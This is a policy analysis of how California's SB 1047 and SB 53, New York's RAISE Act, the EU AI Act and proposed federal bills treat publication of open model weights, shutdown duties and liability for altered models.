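In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball feared that this would still amount to strict liability, especially for developers of open models. That overstates the problem, because strict liability applies however careful a developer was, and these factors all concern care. His more specific worries are better founded. Developers would have had to send the state an annual assessment of how their protocols might fall short, and Ball expected opponents of open models to use these assessments against the developers. The comparison between protocols could also have hurt open developers, who can promise less than a company that runs a closed service.

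Taking reasonable care did not exempt a developer from the ban on release, which depended on the remaining risk. A company that tested its model thoroughly and still found an unreasonable risk could not publish the weights. The open-source objection was therefore strongest against the part of the bill that the amendments changed least. Removing the ban, however, would have left the state with no way to stop a developer from publishing the weights, a decision the developer could not reverse.

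### What counted as help from a model

Another set of changes made the bill stricter for some open releases. The June 5 text excluded some harms, using a rough test of marginal risk, and the committee found this exclusion too broad. Under that exclusion, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill because a person could just as easily have used a knife. The committee limited the exclusion to harms from information that was already public.

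Later drafts counted information as public only if an ordinary person could reasonably access it from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Calvin explained that a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would still fall under the bill. The wording also weakened one of the better arguments for open release, that an equally capable model is already available for download. Information from that other model did not count as public if the model was large enough to be covered.

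The phrase "materially enabled" restored part of the older comparison. In Calvin's example, a criminal modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model made no real difference. A developer could have made a similar argument about a rival model that was already public. It is uncertain whether a court would have accepted it, because the bill excluded covered models as sources of public information but did not exclude them from the question of causation.

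### Who influenced the amendments

In early September, Wiener said he had made several changes to the bill specifically because of open-source advocates' concerns, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). He named the limits on shutdown and on responsibility for heavily altered models. CalChamber, which still opposed the bill in June, acknowledged that the amendments took "important steps" for the open-source community.

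There is much less evidence that Howard was responsible. He sent his objections to the bill's authors on April 29, so they could have read them before the June 5 amendments. But CalChamber had already argued on April 3 that liability should rest with the person who intends harm. Wiener had promised the limits on shutdown and fine-tuning at the town hall, before Howard's June article. Mowshowitz wrote that the 25 percent rule was essentially the fix he had suggested. The committee's analysis quotes CalChamber at length on shutdown but never names Howard or Answer.AI, even in its list of opponents.

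The new definition is the change Howard is most likely to have influenced, because the committee was in contact with him while the drafters were revising it. But the timing is inconclusive. The committee's summary for the June 18 hearing already attached the wording to "artificial intelligence", although the proposed text beneath it still used "artificial intelligence model". Howard's article had come out only the day before, and the committee's wish to match AB 2885 is enough to explain the change.

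Anthropic's influence is the best documented. Over the summer, the company sent Wiener a letter proposing amendments, and Ball and Mowshowitz, who disagreed about the bill, both wrote that he adopted many of them. Anthropic generally does not release its models' weights, so its proposals did not come from the open-source side.

Companies that publish models remained dissatisfied. A week after the August amendments, Ben Brooks (2024) warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might still suppress open releases. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, known for the image model Stable Diffusion.

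### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) first objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system is "deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said it instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

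The second objection resembles Howard's argument that regulators should look at how people use a model. Newsom also praised more than a dozen other bills he had signed that month for addressing specific, known risks. But he may not have taken the argument from Howard, because CalChamber had made the same complaint in June, writing that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications".

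The veto message does not mention open source, model weights or the difference between release and deployment. Its first objection also conflicts with Howard's proposal, which kept the bill's computing threshold. A law that regulated dangerous models of every size could cover many more open releases than SB 1047 did.

Newsom had been more direct on September 17, when he said at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly in the open-source community. He vetoed the bill less than two weeks later but left this concern out of his official reasons. Open-source advocates may still have influenced him, though the veto doesn't show that he accepted their theory.

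Newsom's objection about deployment also fits the bill's purpose poorly. A rule based on high-risk settings makes sense for software that screens job applicants or helps doctors, because the danger depends on where people use it. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon can use a general chatbot or a downloaded model at home. SB 1047 covered models with ordinary uses because they could also help that person.

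Although he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill.

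## How later laws treat the publication of weights

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York have enacted laws on the largest AI models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers such models. All three laws apply to developers who publish weights, so none follows Howard's proposal to regulate deployment but not release. But the two American laws require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and neither now forbids publishing a dangerous model.

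### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to outsiders "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". People who download weights can do all of these things, so publishing weights almost certainly counts as deployment. The law also requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased model weights", which suggests that its drafters expected developers to release some weights.

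SB 53 does not count a company's own use of a model as deployment. This is nearly the opposite of how Howard used the word, since he called publication "release" and counted internal use as deployment. The law regulates internal use separately. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and must send confidential summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

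SB 53 also reuses the definition of an AI model that Howard criticised in 2024, an "engineered or machine-based system". His objection would probably fail here too, because the law treats a model as something that people can combine with other software.

A developer's duties before publication depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. If its annual revenue is $500 million or less, the report only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A larger developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

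Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. As under SB 1047, risks from information that is already public do not count. But SB 53 does not treat information as public if it is available only from another foundation model, while SB 1047 applied that limit only to the largest models. A developer therefore cannot rely on a rival's open model already giving the same answers.

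SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not prohibit them from publishing a model that they found dangerous in their own tests. It does limit publication indirectly, because a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold weights above a certain level of danger, publishing them anyway would break the law. But the developer chooses what to promise, and can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

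The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is 1 percent of the training cost, compared with up to 10 percent for a first violation under SB 1047. Only large developers face this penalty, so a smaller company that published a frontier model without the required report would break the law but owe no civil penalty under that provision.

Legislators considered open models while drafting SB 53. In July 2025, they planned to make developers disclose whether they could fully shut down a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, limited this duty to developers who kept control of the model, because open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". The final law does not require this disclosure.

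The committee's analysis for a September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), quotes a request from CalChamber and two other trade groups for the bill to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified, and to clarify how it applied to open-source models. The enacted law contains no such clause. The same groups complained that the bill put its main duties only on large companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so accepting this complaint could have put heavier duties on some open developers.

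### New York's RAISE Act

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form much closer to SB 1047. The text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defined deploying a frontier model as using it or making it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. This covered publication and most internal use. A large developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and could not deploy it at all if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could have sought a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

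Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists three main changes: a revenue threshold for large developers, lower penalties and a later starting date. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has no ban on risky deployment and no separate duty to install safeguards, which matters more to anyone publishing weights than the other three changes.

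New York's new definition of "deploy" is the same as California's, so it still covers publication but no longer covers a company's own use. New York also copied California's requirements for a framework, transparency reports and confidential summaries on internal use. It kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and added a registration requirement. Before a large developer builds, publishes or runs a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. Filing is therefore a condition of publishing weights, but the state does not judge whether the model is safe.

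New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The EU's open-source exemptions

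The EU AI Act separates models from systems, as Howard does, but regulates both. A "deployer" under the Act is someone who uses an AI system in their work, which is close to Howard's meaning. The Act covers publication under the term "placing on the market", which includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity.

Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

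The European Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly in its guidelines of July 2025. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large companies to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Anyone can download a model with such a licence, but it is not open source under the guidelines.

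The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that California's threshold is ten times higher. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

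The Act does not expressly ban risky releases. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer, because companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to put a model on the market unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign the code.

### A stranger's altered copy

The table compares the duties of a large company that publishes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

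| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover publishing weights? | Yes, as deployment | Yes, as deployment | Yes, as deployment | Yes, as placing on the market |
| How does it treat internal use? | Separate reports | As deployment | Separate reports | A recital says duties should always apply to systemic-risk models |
| What must the company do before publishing? | Publish a framework and risk summaries | Install safeguards; withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework and risk summaries; register | Test and document the model; reduce systemic risks |
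| What is the maximum penalty for a first violation? | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Suppose a company releases a model's weights, and a stranger spends $30,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, then uses the altered copy to make a biological weapon that seriously injures 60 people. SB 53 would not penalise the company for releasing the model, even if its tests had shown that the model could help with such a weapon, as long as it had followed its framework and published honest reports. The company might have to report the attack within 15 days of discovering it. The law requires reports of incidents "pertaining to" a developer's own frontier models, and it is unclear whether this includes a copy that someone else has altered.

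The stranger would probably have no duties under SB 53. A fine-tuned model's computing total includes the original training, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the person has used or intends to use. Someone who spent $30,000 on fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. The stranger would still face criminal charges, and the victims could sue both the stranger and the company, because SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place. The company's risk summary might help the victims show that the company had foreseen the danger, or help the company show that it had taken care.

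If someone directed a cyberattack and used a model only for help, SB 53 would not treat the harm as catastrophic, however large the damage, because its clause on cyberattacks covers only models acting without meaningful human oversight. The July 2025 draft also covered models that could "assist in a cyberattack". The narrower clause that replaced this wording leaves out this common kind of misuse, which developers of open models are least able to block.

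New York's amended law would give much the same results, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting. It creates no new right for victims to sue, but it preserves their existing rights and lets the company argue that someone else was responsible. Under the June 2025 text, the Attorney General could have sued the company if publishing the weights had created an unreasonable risk. That text attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. A company could have argued that a biological attack was possible but not probable.

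In Europe, the company would have had to assess and reduce the risk before publishing the weights, and regulators could fine it for failing to do so. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For this model, that is at least 3.3 × 10^25 operations, close to the limit of 3 × 10^25 in SB 1047. The stranger's fine-tuning would use far less, so the stranger would not be responsible as a provider.

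The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. National law may do so, and so may the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but this exclusion may not protect a company that publishes a model to support its business. The company could still argue that the stranger created the defect by removing the safeguards. The victims would reply that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove, and courts have not yet settled the question.

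### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress could replace the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state AI laws (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. The override would apply to laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That limit resembles Howard's 2023 distinction between development and use, but the draft would not leave development unregulated.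 Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require audits of four leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

A Senate draft goes further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. If the blocking power covered the publication of weights, it would revive the most disputed part of SB 1047 at the national level.

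Politicians have also proposed the shutdown duty again. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system". Spangler reports that Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, has since proposed a kill switch, and that Hochul said New York could investigate the idea. Unless legislators exempt downloaded copies, as California did in 2024, such a duty would in effect prohibit publishing the weights of a covered system.

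In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on these dangers before the November elections. States have continued to legislate, and Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch says will take effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

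### How much came from the open-source critique

The July 2025 committee analysis is the clearest evidence that arguments about open models affected a later law. It accepted that developers cannot shut down published models and limited the proposed disclosure for that reason. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also notes that SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, which critics had called a barrier to open-source development. This argument concerns developers' control over published models. Wiener had already accepted it in 2024, and it does not depend on Howard's distinction between release and deployment.

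The source of the rest of SB 53's lighter approach is better documented. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency. The committee describes the bill as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The September analysis lists neither Howard nor Answer.AI among the bill's supporters or opponents. The enacted law mentions the open-source community only as one of the groups whose views the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions.

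When New York removed the release ban, open developers got much of what they had wanted from California. But the change also freed closed developers from the ban, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* attributes the amendment to negotiations between Hochul and legislators, which brought the law closer to California's. The amendment resembles Howard's position, but that isn't evidence that he influenced it.

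The EU exemptions cannot have come from the debate over SB 1047, because negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced his bill. They also conflict with Howard's argument that open access would matter most if models became extremely powerful, because the EU withdraws its exemption from the most powerful models.
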